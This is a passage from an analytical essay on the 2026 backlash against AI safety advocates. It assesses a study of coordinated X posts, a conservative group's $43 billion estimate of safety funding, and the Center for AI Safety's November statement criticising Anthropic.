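Coxon's resignation brought weeks of serious coverage and then a backlash. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, used keyword searches to collect over 10,000 posts from X and identified dozens of accounts attacking AI safety advocates. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or criticising METR, the nonprofit that tests AI models. The number of posts in every category jumped immediately after the resignation. He found that much of the posting and sharing came from accounts tied to the White House, Andreessen Horowitz, Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action and similar groups.

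Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) is typical of the attacks. It describes METR as Anthropic's favoured evaluator and brings up its chief executive's views on open borders, which have no bearing on whether METR tests models well.

Johnston's analysis shows that people with an interest in light regulation helped to spread these attacks. It doesn't show that they organised them, because a post with 173 million views would have provoked a burst of replies anyway. His method also started from accounts that were promoting the attacks, so it can't be used to estimate what share of sceptics have industry ties. Suppose 1,000 people criticise AI safety groups. Fifty have industry ties and post 40 times each, and the other 950 post twice each. The fifty would write 2,000 of the 3,900 posts, a little over half, despite being only 5% of the critics. Johnston also has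 a side in the dispute, since he writes for Model Republic, which belongs to the Midas Project, a group that campaigns against AI companies' conduct. He does say that safety groups are well funded too and deserve scepticism.

He also found active critics with no known industry ties, including some on the left who dismiss the fears as industry hype. Many of the best-known sceptics, including Narayanan and Bender, have no known ties either, and Lennard, in the column, is as hostile to AI billionaires as to their warnings. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) describes a contest among many factions rather than two sides. Timnit Gebru, a former Google researcher who thinks talk of extinction distracts from present harms, shares little with Sacks except doubt about the extinction warnings. Leading the Future would have no reason to pay her, since she wants more restrictions on the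 companies its donors own.

### How to reach $43 billion

The largest sum cited in the dispute appears in *The $43 Billion Machine*, a report by the Bull Moose Project, a conservative group that wants federal law to override the states' AI rules. The report's total consists of $5.9 billion that effective altruists and the people behind Anthropic have already given and $37.8 billion that they have promised, so about 86% of it is unspent.

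Most of the promised money appears to be shares that Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away. The pledges don't have to go to AI safety or politics, and their value depends on the share price. Counting them at the $112 billion they were worth when Anthropic went public would raise the total to about $118 billion, even though nobody had donated more money.

Much of the $5.9 billion had nothing to do with AI. Coefficient Giving's grants account for $3.9 billion, about two-thirds, including its spending on malaria and other causes. The Bull Moose Project also counts donors who disagree with one another. One is Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and early backer of OpenAI, who is publicly optimistic about AI. Political donations make up $611 million of the total. If the report is right that 99.8% of these went to Democrats, Republicans have a fair reason to distrust the donors, but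 that doesn't show whether the donations raised anyone's catastrophe estimate.

### "Not a safe AI company"

The Bull Moose Project counts the Center for AI Safety as part of this machine. In 2023 the center published the one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and Amodei signed it. Coefficient Giving has given the center millions of dollars. If safety groups protect Anthropic because their donors own its shares, we would expect the center to have kept quiet in November 2026, when the company was about to go public.

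On 18 November, the centre released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement says that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also criticised Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally. The Next Web reported that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance as fast as possible, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The centre counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week.

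The statement is good evidence against the charge that donors' shares keep safety groups loyal to Anthropic, though it covers only one group. The centre was also connected to a competitor of Anthropic, Musk's xAI, which its director, Dan Hendrycks, has advised for a token salary. Pinker has long dismissed fears of extinction from AI, so the people who signed didn't share a catastrophe estimate. Investors don't seem to have minded the statement much, since Anthropic's $1.5 trillion debut followed later that month.
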